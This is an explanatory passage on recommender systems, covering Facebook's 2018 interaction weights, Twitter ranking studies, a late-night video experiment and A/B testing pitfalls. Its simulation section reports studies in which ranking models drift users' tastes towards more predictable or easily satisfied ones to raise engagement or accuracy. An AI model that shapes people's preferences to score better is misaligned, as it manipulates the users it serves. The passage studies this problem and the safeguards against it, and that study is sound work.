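Researchers can test whether real rankings depart from what users say they want by asking the users. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 and had them install a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers separately collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, mixed together in random order.

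The table lists the main differences between the algorithm's choices and the chronological ones in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely answers vary.

| Outcome, as judged by the reader | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Author expresses anger, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Tweet is partisan | +0.24 |
| Tweet is hostile to the other political side | +0.24 |
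| Reader feels better about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader feels better about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's algorithm did slightly better than the chronological feed at giving people tweets they wanted. It did worse on politics, where it favoured angry tweets. The researchers had expected people to feel happier and less angry when reading the tweets it chose, because Twitter tests whether its feed keeps people coming back. Readers did feel happier (by 0.12 standard deviations), but they also felt angrier (by 0.27 standard deviations).

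The effects are small to moderate, and the sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall. Rating twenty tweets one by one also differs from scrolling past them, and some people may have said no to hostile tweets because that seemed the respectable answer. But ratings by GPT-4, a language model, were similar to the readers' ratings of tone and partisanship, so the results on those two measures don't depend only on readers' biases.

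Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, builds a general theory on findings like these. Lerman defines functional misalignment as a structural mismatch between what a system optimises, which is predictable behaviour, and what people want, need or value. The system works as designed, but it learns from skewed signals. Fast, emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and vary less from person to person, so they are easier to predict, and a system that learns to predict behaviour learns mostly about them. Lerman adds two further mechanisms. Systems are retrained on behaviour they have already changed, and some effects appear only when millions of people interact.

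The claim about predictability is the most useful part, because researchers could test it by comparing how well models predict impulsive and considered choices. Lerman doesn't run that test, and the paper has no new data. Lerman also makes the much bigger claim that the same mechanism causes political polarisation and poor adolescent mental health, but accepts that researchers still dispute whether social media causes mental health problems.

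### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's 2018 overhaul of its News Feed is an example of a proxy going wrong, and it is well documented because a former employee, Frances Haugen, disclosed many of the company's internal documents. Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that Facebook would favour posts from friends and family and posts that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people". Zuckerberg said that research had found interacting with people to be better for well-being than passively watching videos, and predicted that the change would reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

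Facebook also had a second, less publicised aim, which was to keep people using the platform. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported from internal documents that comments, likes and reshares had all declined during 2017, and that the company feared people might eventually stop using Facebook. The two aims could be compatible. An employee told colleagues in a training video that the company had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

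Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that staff had little more than a month to turn these aims into numbers. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also analysed experiments in which some posts got extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write. Their scale for the first half of 2018 gave each interaction a number of points.

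| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

The 30 points often quoted for a comment applied only to significant comments, which needed at least five distinct words or similar units. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, report that until 2020 a trivial comment such as "yes" or a full stop was worth 15 likes. Hagey and Horwitz put event replies at 30 points, but Metz's figure of 15 is probably better for the launch, since it comes from the internal note that set out the scale. Facebook also multiplied the total by a figure for how close the people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

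An invented example shows how the comment weight affects ranking. Post A has a 0.20 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a significant comment, while post B has a 0.05 chance of each. With both weights at 1, A scores 0.21 and B scores 0.10. With the comment weight raised to 30, A scores 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50 and B scores 0.05 + 1.50 = 1.55. B ranks above A at any comment weight above 3.75, so a much smaller increase would also have reversed the order.

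The closeness multiplier was meant to keep the feed focused on friends. Suppose A's interactions come from friends and count in full, while B's come from strangers. B's score then drops to 0.465, just below A's. If B's interactions come from fellow group members instead, B scores 0.775 and still ranks above A. Whether a friend's holiday photographs ranked above a quarrel could depend on whether the people quarrelling were strangers or fellow group members.

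The weights fitted the second aim better than the first. The experiments with extra likes and comments measured how much people would post. As the researcher Jenna Burrell pointed out to Metz, nobody appears to have asked users about the content of the posts and comments. Facebook already had evidence that comments miss much of what people value. Wang and Zhuo (2015), in *Taking into Account More Actions on Videos*, wrote for the company that people often don't want to like, comment on or share posts that are meaningful to them.

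### What followed the change

Facebook got much of the interaction it wanted. Its tests in August 2018 found that the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. In November 2019 company researchers called the change "beneficial for most metrics" during 2018, including revenue. Reports conflict on whether people spent more time on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz write that time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while Metz describes a company note that recorded more time spent looking at the feed. But by April 2018 the change was reducing daily use among Android users in India, and by the end of September Facebook had put more video back into the feed in 11 countries.

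There is less evidence on well-being, the stated aim, and most of it shows little or no change. Cunningham and colleagues report that a 2018 holdout test found a 0.5 per cent increase in the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users who had experienced six months of such changes and users who had not. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, many felt that their feeds had got worse.

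So the change had no detectable effect on well-being. This doesn't rule out harm from its influence on what publishers and politicians chose to post, since people in both groups would have seen those posts.

Publishers began complaining the same year. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook about a post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's posts on animals and self-care did poorly. Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had its own reasons to complain, since it had lost 13 per cent of its traffic in the first half of 2018, but Facebook's data were consistent with his complaint. In November 2018 a Facebook researcher found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments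 got more clicks, and then found the same pattern when 13 other popular publishers and domains were included.

Political parties described a similar effect to Facebook. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that its posts had shifted from half positive and half negative to 80 per cent negative, and attributed this to the change. Spanish parties said they tried not to attack their opponents but that "you use what works". Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India.

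These are the parties' own accounts, and politicians have an interest in blaming an algorithm for their campaigning. Hagey and Horwitz also cite an outside firm's finding that insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics rose by 43 per cent in 15 months. The count starts after the autumn 2017 clashes over Catalan independence, and those clashes could explain much of the rise. Facebook's spokesman replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. That is true, but staff had claimed in their memos only that the new formula rewarded divisive posts and that publishers and parties had responded.

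This appears to involve two of the failures in Manheim and Garrabrant's classification. Comments were correlated with closeness between friends, but increasing the number of comments didn't make friends closer. Publishers and political parties then learned what earned comments and made more of it.

### Which weights Facebook changed

Facebook staff proposed changes to parts of the formula. In April 2019 a data scientist suggested limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original poster. Others focused on "downstream MSI", which raised a post's score if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. In early tests, reducing this bonus for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Staff then proposed extending the change to other subjects.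 Anna Stepanov, who presented the idea, wrote in an internal memo that Zuckerberg was open to testing it but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

Under that condition, proposed fixes to MSI were judged by their effect on MSI. The metric was supposed to measure meaningful interaction, but the staff argued that part of the score came from interactions that weren't meaningful. If they were right, removing those interactions was bound to lower the score. In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political content.

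The clearest before-and-after evidence comes from the weight Facebook gave the "angry" emoji. Merrill and Oremus report that it counted as much as five likes in 2017, four in 2018, then one and a half, and finally zero in September 2020. When the weight reached zero, Facebook's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before.

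The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defended the original weights. Facebook had given every emoji reaction five points, on the reasonable view that a rarer reaction is a stronger sign of interest than a like. People used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so most of the points from emoji went to posts that people loved. But Facebook's analysts found in 2019 that "angry" was much more frequent on civic misinformation, toxic political posts and anti-vaccine content, so its weight could raise those posts considerably even if it added little to the average post.

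Some weights undermined other parts of the system. Facebook gave live video up to 600 times the usual weight to encourage people to use it, which helped some low-quality videos spread extremely fast. Facebook also set no upper limit on scores. An average post scored a few hundred, but a few posts scored as much as a billion. The usual penalty for a suspect post was to halve its score, which could still leave it at the top of the feed.

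### The case for ranking by engagement

Platforms still have reason to consider what people do. Experiments have repeatedly found that people use a feed more when it is ranked by predicted engagement. Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook users with a semi-chronological feed spent 3 per cent less time on the site after ten days, and that their use was still falling when the test ended. In larger experiments in 2020, similar feeds reduced time by an average of 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram over three months. Time alone could reflect compulsion, but retention is better evidence that people value an app, because those who return after a day away have had time to think. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, too, someone who returns expects to gain something.

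Users' choices also provide information that is hard to get in other ways. Practitioners at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop thought that bookmarking a post, following its author or writing a long comment is generally a better guide to long-term retention than a quick tap. Few people answer surveys, and nobody could rate every post. Those who do answer tend to give fours and fives on a five-point scale, and they answer "Do you like this post?" differently from "Is this post good for the world?" A platform that overrules users' behaviour also has to rely on someone else's judgment of what they really want.

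These arguments justify using engagement, but not using it alone, and adding other aims may reduce engagement only slightly. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) models a system that repeatedly suggests items to a user and adapts as it learns. In the model, the policy that produces the most engagement differs from the one that gives the user the most value, but a compromise policy comes close to the best possible result on both. It gives the user much more value than the most engaging policy does, with only a tiny loss of engagement. Facebook provides a real example, since its users were no less active after it cut the weight of the "angry" emoji to zero.

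### Repairing the objective

Stray and colleagues point out that critics who want platforms to stop optimising engagement have to say what to optimise instead. One answer is a better kind of engagement. Viewers click before they have seen the video, so a misleading title gets as many clicks as an honest one. In 2012 YouTube began counting watch time as well as clicks, which made such titles less profitable. The change didn't remove the problem that Kleinberg and colleagues describe, because moreish content raises watch time.

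Quality scores, by contrast, rate an item regardless of who is looking at it, for example on whether it is informative, toxic or spam. Adding them can reduce engagement at first but increase it later. When YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower, watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in the holdout group. Facebook ran the opposite experiment, removing many quality terms from the formula for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4 per cent more posts viewed, but after two years they were less active than other users.

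Who engages with a comment can also indicate its quality. Facebook found in 2020 that comments that drew engagement from people of different political views tended to be much better than those popular with one side, with less bullying and more respectful language. A ranking that rewards this kind of agreement still relies on users' behaviour, but a partisan insult is less likely to score well.

Platforms can also ask people directly. In an item-level survey, the company asks a small random sample of users about one post, then trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook also used predicted answers to "Is this post worth your time?" to rank political content, which reduced views of misinformation by 12 per cent. However, the predictions are weak. One platform reported a typical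 correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. A team that optimized heavily for these predictions would face Goodhart's law again, and its measure of the answers would be worse than the measure many platforms have of clicks.

Even if a system predicted accurately what people say they want, giving it to them can conflict with other aims. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each participant's roughly twenty tweets by whether the person had said they wanted to see tweets like them. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, they greatly reduced it and avoided the tilt towards the reader's own side.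 They chose that rule based on their own judgement of what is good for society, and no participant had asked for it.

Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) made such judgements explicit in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*. They gave three language models the recent viewing histories of 97 Americans and had the models reorder the 30 videos in YouTube's sidebar. When told only to personalise, the models matched people's interests better than YouTube's order did, but they narrowed the range of political views. Two of the three also moved conspiratorial or extreme videos up the list for people who had watched such videos before. When the researchers also told the models to broaden the range and demote those videos, exposure to the videos fell substantially with all three models. The resulting lists were less relevant than the purely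 personalised ones but more relevant than YouTube's.

No live users took part, so the test can't show whether people would have watched the reordered videos. The labels are also unreliable. Human judges agreed with the researchers' automatic labelling on only 62 per cent of the videos it flagged as conspiratorial or extreme, and the two main annotators often disagreed with each other.

*Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift* (Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets a news publisher choose the mix of subjects that readers see. The method multiplies each article's predicted probability of a click by the ratio of its category's target share to the share the model would give that category. If the model would give opinion pieces 5 per cent and the editors want 10 per cent, the method doubles every opinion piece's probability, then rescales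 all the probabilities so that they add up to one.

The researchers tested the method on more than 13 million records from the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet. Moving towards an editorial mix slightly improved ranking accuracy, while moving towards equal shares for every category generally reduced it. The mix itself changed only modestly. On a scale where zero means a perfect match with the editorial target, the main version of the method went from 3.80 to 3.42 at best, while an older method reached 0.50. The researchers inferred the target from the articles the editors had made available for recommendation, without asking the editors what mix they wanted, so it was itself a proxy for the editors' judgement.

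## How systems learn from the effects they cause

Even if a team fixed its system's objective, it would still have to train the system on records that earlier versions helped produce. Suppose a video app ranks clips by the right objective, the chance that the viewer will find each one worthwhile. For one new user, the model estimates that chance at 20 per cent for football clips and 5 per cent for gardening clips. The football estimate is correct, but the true chance for gardening is 30 per cent. The app shows football, the user finds one clip in five worthwhile, and the log matches the prediction. The gardening error goes undetected because the user never sees a gardening clip.

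The remedy, which engineers call exploration, is to show some items whose value to the user is uncertain and learn from the response. This usually reduces engagement somewhat at first, since many of these items are worse than the ones they replace. A company can also explore by accident, when it promotes something for an unrelated reason and the system trains on the results. Luo and colleagues argue that this happened when a platform tried to get its users to go to bed.

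### The sleep-reminder experiment

For eight days in the spring of 2022, a Chinese short-video platform ran a campaign against late-night use. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded bedtime reminders, generally under thirty seconds long. The company presented the campaign as a service to users' well-being, but it also had a commercial reason, since people who lose sleep over an app may eventually stop using it. The campaign was also an internal experiment that let the company study how a change in ranking affects both users and the system's later learning.

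Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users randomly chosen to get the one-off score bonus between 1 and 5 a.m. with 100,000 others, all active on the first day. The bonus raised a clip's chances of being shown but didn't guarantee it, and many users never opened the app during those hours, so only 18.48 per cent of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2.26 per cent of the second.

During the campaign, the group with the bonus used the app 14.75 per cent more late at night than the comparison group, and 2.18 per cent more overall. The gap narrowed afterwards but lasted for weeks. The table uses weekly totals, so its figures for the campaign differ slightly from the daily ones.

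| Period | Late-night use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +13.8% | +2.1% |
| 1 week later | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| 4 weeks later | +5.0% | +0.9% |
| 8 weeks later | +3.6% | No detectable difference |

The evidence for a lasting effect is much stronger for late-night use than for total use. Total use stayed detectably higher for six weeks after the campaign, but in three of those weeks the difference was statistically significant only by the loosest customary standard.

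The reminders may have worked on a few people. Among users who had not opened the app at night in the week before the campaign, those in the bonus group spent about 2 per cent less time on it at night than their counterparts. That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

### Forced exploration

Luo and colleagues propose that the platform had been showing some users less celebrity content than they would have liked. The system seldom showed it to them, so it recorded few reactions from which to learn that they wanted more. The bonus put a celebrity in front of these users, they responded, and the system changed their feeds accordingly. The researchers call this forced exploration.

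Their model describes the system's revised estimate of a user's taste as

m = (1 − ω)m₀ + ωθ

Here m₀ is the old estimate of how much of the feed should be celebrity content, θ (theta) is the share that would actually suit the user best, and ω (omega) is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the new evidence should be given. Changing the policy has a cost, so the platform does it only when m differs from m₀ by more than a threshold.

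Suppose the platform estimates the best share of celebrity content at 2 per cent, the true figure is 10 per cent, and the threshold for changing the feed is a move of 2 percentage points in the estimate. Ordinary use produces little evidence about celebrities, so ω is 0.1, the estimate rises only to 2.8 per cent, and the feed stays the same. The bonus raises ω to 0.5 and the estimate to 6 per cent, so the platform changes the feed, and the change outlasts the bonus. These figures are invented, and the model depends on the assumed threshold. The researchers saw what the platform recommended and what people watched, but not the updates inside the system.

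### Checks and rival explanations

The evidence that the bonus caused the rise in use is strong. The two groups had almost identical late-night use in the week before the campaign. About 68,500 users never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign, so the bonus could not reach them. Among these users, the two groups were equally likely to see a reminder and spent equal time on the app. Time spent on live streams, which the short-video ranking does not control, did not change.

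The evidence that the system's learning kept the effect going is less direct. After the campaign, the bonus group's feeds contained relatively more games (up 3.9 per cent) and anime (up 2.5 per cent), and fewer videos about books (down 2.4 per cent) and cars (down 1.8 per cent). Subjects that had often appeared alongside celebrity content in people's feeds before the campaign generally gained more. Luo and colleagues argue that a clip that only persuaded or amused people would have had a brief effect and would not have changed the feed in this way.

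They took more seriously the possibility that the clips had worked as advertisements for celebrity content. To test it, they split viewing into two parts:

Videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos that the user plays

If the clips worked as advertising, they should mainly have raised the share played, especially for subjects close to celebrity entertainment. The share did rise for almost every subject, but closeness to celebrity content made no clear difference to it and affected only what the system recommended. The researchers conclude that advertising alone is unlikely to explain the results, though they cannot rule out that the clips made people fonder of the platform in general. Live-stream viewing did not change, which is evidence against that possibility.

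Two of the findings fit the theory less well than the researchers suggest. If the campaign revealed a hidden taste for celebrities, celebrity content should have gained a lot, but its share of the feed was only 0.6 per cent higher in the eight weeks after the campaign, a much smaller gain than games had. The theory also predicts that the system would change most for people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, because its predictions would be least certain for them. The estimated changes follow that pattern, with a rise of 1.7 per cent in the middle fifth of users and almost none in the top fifth, but the differences between the groups are not statistically significant.

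These checks do not rule out the possibility that the late nights caused the changes in the feed, rather than the other way around. The platform's scores depend partly on the time of day, but the comparisons of subjects cover whole days. If games and anime score well at 2 a.m., anyone who starts staying up later will see more of them, even if the system has learned nothing new about that person's tastes.

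### Whether one clip could do so much

The bonus changed whether a user saw a reminder for only about 16 per cent of the group, and those people account for the whole difference, so the effect on them was much larger than the average. The researchers estimate that seeing a reminder because of the bonus raised a person's late-night use during the campaign by 93 per cent and their total use by 13.5 per cent. At a typical 400 videos a day, the boosted clip was one of roughly 3,200 over the eight days. Luo and colleagues call the effects unusually large for so small a change, but say they may be underestimates because the system that produced the comparison group's feeds also trained on the other group's reactions.

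Mahajan, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *PIE*, report an experiment on Facebook Watch, Facebook's video service. For four weeks, about 6 per cent of the videos some users saw were by creators who were new to them. The researchers also trained two versions of the ranking model, one with the data from these videos and one without, which let them separate the effect of seeing unfamiliar videos from the effect of training the model on that data.

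| Change | Effect on engagement |
|---|---|
| Users see unfamiliar videos, but the model does not learn from them | −0.53% |
| The model learns from them, but users do not see any | +0.28% |
| Both | No significant change |

Users who got both formed more lasting links with creators (up 3.5 per cent), but did not watch more video or come back more often. The comparison with the sleep campaign is rough, because Facebook's test of learning alone measured what a shared model gains from other people's data, while the reminder clips would have acted mostly through each user's own profile. Even so, 6 per cent of impressions on Facebook Watch produced a far smaller gain than Luo and colleagues attribute to a single clip.

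An effect of this size is more plausible if the clip only started the process. A familiar face might keep some viewers watching for another ten minutes at 2 a.m. The system would log those minutes, tailor the next night's feed slightly better to that hour, and log a longer session. After a week, it would have learned from hundreds of ordinary videos. This explanation still involves a feedback loop, but it doesn't require a hidden taste for celebrities. A platform could test it with Facebook's design by showing the clips to two groups and leaving one group's later viewing out of the training data.

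The campaign very probably increased late-night use, and the system's learning probably helped prolong the increase, but it is unproven that one clip revealed tastes strong enough to explain most of it. The extra use also doesn't show that people were better off, because Kleinberg and colleagues' model implies that people can get either more or less value from longer sessions.

Luo and colleagues suggest that platforms could deliberately run similar campaigns to discover what users like, though they acknowledge that this conflicts with the original campaign's purpose. A company that repeated the campaign after reading their results could no longer call the extra late-night use unforeseen.

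### Small differences that grow

A simple list of the most popular items is enough to create feedback, because people choose from the top of the list and their choices keep those items there. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested how far this feedback can separate success from quality. They built a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked.

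Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs, and the researchers used their downloads to measure each song's quality. The rest also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts, which all started at zero. This let them observe eight separate outcomes for the same 48 songs, which is impossible in a real market.

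In all eight worlds, popular songs took a larger share of downloads than they did among visitors who chose without seeing the counts. The most popular songs also differed from world to world. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In a second version, the researchers listed songs by downloads instead of placing them at random in a grid, and success became more unequal and harder to predict.

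*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, showed visitors false download counts that reversed the songs' true order of popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

Music Lab studied real people in an artificial market with few songs, one visit per person and no personalisation. Its designers expected social influence to be far stronger outside the laboratory. A personalised feed might weaken the effect by steering people to different items, or strengthen it by hiding unpopular ones, and the experiment does not show which. It does show that a song's success is poor evidence that it was better than its rivals. A recommendation system that trains on download counts treats songs that were lucky early on as if they were better, and recommending them increases their downloads further.

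### How creators respond

Creators rarely know the ranking function, but they can see how many views each of their videos gets. By making more of what gets views, they can change a system's data without trying to game it. Suppose a baker posts ten videos, and the one in which the cake collapses gets five times as many views as the others. The baker includes a collapse in four of the next ten, and other bakers notice and do the same. People who enjoy baking now watch more collapsing cakes, partly because there are more of them to watch. A model retrained on that month's log then predicts that these viewers like videos of collapsing cakes.

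After Facebook changed its ranking in 2018, publishers and political parties reported posting more divisive material, though the evidence is largely their own testimony. Firm measurements of such responses are rare because an ordinary A/B test cannot provide them. Both groups of users choose from the same stock of content, so anything creators do in response to the new ranking reaches both groups.

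Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, avoided this problem on a short-video platform with billions of users by dividing the videos as well as the users. A test on 5 per cent of users, for example, used a 5 per cent sample of videos, and each half of the users could see only its own half of the sample. For one half, the system reserved some places in the feed for new and little-watched videos. A video stopped qualifying for these places once it had attracted a set number of positive reactions, and the researchers counted its success only from that point.

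With the reserved places, 119 per cent more videos gained over 100 positive reactions within a week, and 59 per cent more gained over 1,000. After three months, about 50 per cent more videos had reached each higher level of popularity, up to 10 million reactions. The gap between the two halves kept widening during the experiment. Su and colleagues attribute this to creators, who made more videos that found an audience when the system gave newcomers a chance.

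This is evidence from a deployed system that creators respond to ranking, but the researchers mention it only in passing. They do not report whether creators posted more often, made better videos or copied what had worked. The response they found was also welcome. In a separate test, Su and colleagues hid a random part of the platform's videos from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied users fell, and the drop grew over time, so a ranking that discourages new creators may eventually drive away users as well.

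### Results from simulated users

Most of what is known about the long-run behaviour of feedback loops comes from simulations, because no company would let researchers repeatedly retrain a live feed to see where it ends up. Researchers write the rules that the simulated users follow, so simulations can show that an effect is possible and what it depends on, but not how common or how large it is on real platforms.

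Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt's *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) simulated communities of 100 users, with ten new items added at each step. Each user had fixed tastes and chose one item per step, based on how much they expected to like it and how high it ranked in their list. The study measured the similarity between two users' choices by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number chosen by at least one of them. For example, two people who have each watched ten videos, with four in common, score 4/16, or 0.25.

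People with similar tastes should make some of the same choices, so the researchers compared each recommendation method with an ideal one that knew everyone's tastes. When they trained a method only once, users' choices briefly became a little too similar and then returned to the ideal level. When they retrained the methods at every step on the choices those methods had influenced, all except random recommendation pushed the overlap between similar users above the ideal level. The overlap kept growing without a matching gain in how much users liked what they chose. The users who benefited least tended to be those whose choices had converged the most.

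Users' tastes did not change in this simulation. Their choices converged only because of what the lists showed them, and the simulation was designed to give list position a strong effect. A user would choose the tenth item only if it was worth more than six times as much as the top item. Users also could not leave, and the recommendation methods did no deliberate exploration. In a preliminary trial, the researchers weighted some recorded choices more than others to correct for the system's influence, which made users' choices less alike and more rewarding. Similar corrections on a real platform might reduce the problem considerably.

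Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a system's predictions of clicks can become more accurate either because the system has improved or because its users have become easier to predict. They built a toy news site to test whether the training method affects which of these happens. After each visit, the user's interest in the subject of the top article rises. Users visit more often if they like the top article and less often if they don't. The audience is therefore certain to change, and the experiment measures how much.

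Krueger and colleagues compared an ordinary model with one trained by population-based training. In this method, twenty copies of the model learn side by side, and after every ten steps copies of the most accurate fifth replace the least accurate fifth. The method produced accurate predictions sooner, but users' interests also drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed more quickly. The extra drift appeared only in models that were right more than 60 per cent of the time.

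Each model was trained only to get its next prediction right, so its own objective did not reward changing the audience. But every ten steps, the training method copied models that scored well, which rewarded those whose earlier recommendations had happened to leave them with predictable readers. A company that tries several versions of a feed and keeps whichever scores best after a few weeks may be selecting in a similar way, though the researchers did not test this. They tried moving the models between audiences so that none would benefit from readers it had shaped, which worked in two simpler tests but failed on the toy news site.

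A company might want to know before launch how a new system would change people's tastes. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes training a model on old logs to infer how tastes respond to recommendations, then simulating the same users with the new system. Since tastes also change for good reasons, the paper compares the simulated tastes with two baselines: the tastes people started with, and the tastes they would have developed if the system had shown them items at random.

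They tested this on simulated users, whose true tastes they knew. One system optimized for immediate engagement and another for engagement over a longer period. A safeguarded version of each was also rewarded for choices that the user would have valued under the two comparison tastes. The table shows how valuable the chosen items were to users under each set of tastes.

| System | Tastes at the time | Starting tastes | Tastes after random items |
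|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Immediate, safeguarded | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, safeguarded | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term system achieved the most engagement by shifting people's tastes towards ones that were easier to satisfy. Judged by their original tastes, their eventual choices were worthless. The safeguard largely prevented this shift, but engagement was 30 per cent lower than with the unsafeguarded long-term system. When the researchers inferred tastes from logs, as a company would have to, the method still ranked the safeguarded system above the unsafeguarded one, but it overrated the unsafeguarded one.

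Carroll and colleagues set up the simulation so that a long-term system would gain by shifting users' tastes, and they note that this may not be true of every real platform. The safeguard would also penalize any unusual change in taste, even if a music service had taught someone to love opera.

A more basic obstacle on a live platform is that logs record what people chose, not what they like. Someone who watches more anime in June than in April may have come to like it more, or may have seen more of it in the feed. The sleep-reminder data do not show which happened to that platform's users. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much recommendation systems shift people's preferences in undesirable ways in practice.

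## What experiments miss, and what they have found

Activity logs cannot show whether a feed has changed its users' tastes, but a randomised experiment can show the effects of a change in ranking. Most of a platform's experiments are meant to help a team decide quickly whether to launch something, and a test can do that well while missing a serious harm.

### Metrics that rise when the product gets worse

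During an experiment on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, a bug gave some users very poor search results. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, report that queries per user rose by over 10 per cent and revenue per user by over 30 per cent. People searched again when they didn't find what they wanted, and they clicked on more advertisements, which now looked relevant compared with the ordinary results. Bing's executives had long-term goals for its share of all searches and its revenue, so a team that considered only those goals would have launched the bug.

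Kohavi and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, break the number of queries down as follows:

Queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

An experiment's design fixes the number of users in each group, so a test can't measure whether a better product would attract more users. The number of queries per session (a spell of searching that ends after 30 minutes of inactivity) is ambiguous, because a rise may mean that people are struggling and a fall may mean that they have given up. Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommend judging changes mainly by sessions per user, since satisfied people come back.

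In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people each search in ten sessions a month and make two queries per session, for a total of 20,000. A bug raises queries per session to 2.2 and the total to 22,000. Some months later, people have started using a rival and average only eight sessions, so the total falls to 17,600. A two-week test would show only the rise. Counting post views can mislead a feed's builders in the same way, since someone who scrolls longer because nothing is worth watching also views more posts.

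Sometimes a metric rises only because a change affects how the company counts. Microsoft's engineers once added code that slightly slowed the page whenever someone clicked on a search result, and recorded clicks went up. Some browsers cancel the message that reports a click when the user leaves the page, and in Safari this sometimes lost over half of the messages. The delay gave more of them time to arrive. Internet Explorer didn't cancel these messages, so comparing browsers would reveal that the increase came from how clicks were recorded.

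### Effects that take longer than the test

Even with a good metric, an experiment can miss effects that appear after it ends. When Facebook removed many quality terms from the ranking of some users' feeds, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. Cunningham and colleagues report that the terms aimed at clickbait and "ad farms" had the biggest impact. People may click on misleading headlines for a long time before they stop trusting the feed, which would explain the delay. By contrast, when YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time fell at first and recovered later.

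At Microsoft, by contrast, Kohavi and colleagues looked for experiments in which a statistically significant effect had later become significant in the opposite direction, as users got used to a feature or tired of it, and found none. Effects more often grew in their original direction, so they saw little value in extending a test that was significantly negative after a couple of weeks. YouTube would have abandoned its demotion under that rule, provided the early fall was statistically significant. The two sets of evidence are compatible if reversals usually take longer than Microsoft's tests lasted. Facebook's and YouTube's results may also be well known because they are surprising, so it is unclear how common reversals are.

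Early results can also mislead. Even if a change has no effect, the first day's result has a 67 per cent chance of falling outside the range that would contain 95 per cent of three-week results. As more data come in, the estimate drifts towards zero, and a team with a disappointing first day can mistake this for users coming to like its feature. Kohavi and colleagues show a convincing upward trend like this from a test in which both groups had the same product.

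Running a test for longer usually makes its estimates more precise, but this isn't true of sessions per user. The gap in session counts between people who visit daily and people who visit once widens over time, which roughly cancels out the benefit of having more users. For a more precise estimate, a company has to put more people in the test from the start.

The effects of a test can also outlast it. Another bug gave one group of Bing users a very bad experience, and their behaviour had not fully recovered three months later. A company that reuses the same groups in its next experiment may attribute the old damage to the new change.

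### How many users a test needs

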